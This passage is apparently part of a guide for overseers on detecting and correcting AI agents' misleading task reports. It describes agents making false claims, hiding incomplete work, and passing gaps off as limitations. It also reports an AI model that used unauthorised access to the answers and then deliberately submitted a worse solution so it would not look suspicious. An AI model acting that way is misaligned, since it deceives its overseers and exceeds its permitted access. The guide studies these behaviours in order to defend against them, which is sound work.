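3. *Change what the agent expects to be rewarded.* The overseer compares reports under different descriptions of the grader, and compares announced checks with secret ones. If false claims rise when the agent expects no check, the incentive fix comes next, and the overseer should stop using announced checks to estimate reliability. If nothing changes, the agent may have a habit that needs retraining, although it may also have disbelieved the descriptions.
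4. *Correct the reward.* The developer improves detection, stops rewarding false claims and rewards accurate admissions. If the agent starts to hedge or give up on jobs that it used to finish, the penalty or the reward for admissions is too high.
5. *Improve the estimates.* The overseer corrects the agent's stated confidence using past results, and the developer trains it on reliable outcomes. This training should follow step 4 if the grader favours confident reports. If overconfidence levels off well above zero, the developer should return to step 4.
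6. *Measure again on work that the agent has no reason to think anyone will check.* A new model, grader or type of task sends the overseer back to the first step.

The best next remedy can change after each fix. In the example with 60 strategic reports, the incentive fix leaves 12 strategic and 36 sincere ones. Only 25% of the remaining reports are strategic, well below the 46% break-even point, so the calibration fix should come next. If the overseer had started with the calibration fix, 82% of the remaining reports would be strategic, and the incentive fix should come next.

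### Signs that a remedy has only moved the problem

A fall in false claims is an improvement only if omissions don't replace them. When Smyth and colleagues required subagents, explicit false claims became less common, but nearly all the reports on incomplete reviews still hid the gap. The overseer should therefore count honest admissions as well as false claims.

Misleading reports may also contain very little that is false. In *Trilemma*, eight of the 41 false claims were invented outright. Most started from something true, such as real earlier work, and drew a conclusion that other evidence contradicted. A detector that looks only for invented facts would miss most of these, and a penalty based on it could push agents towards making this kind of claim.

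Sometimes the agent mentions the gap but makes it easy to overlook. When reviewers told Greenblatt's agents that work was missing, the agents often called it a documented limitation or left it for future work. A limitations section that grows while the amount of finished work stays the same is a warning sign. A rise in hedging is also a warning sign if the hedges are equally common in complete and incomplete reviews, because they don't help the user tell the two apart.

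A modest result isn't proof of honesty either. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An overseer who looks only for implausibly good results would have missed this. Checking the transcript is better, since it can show that the agent opened the answers.
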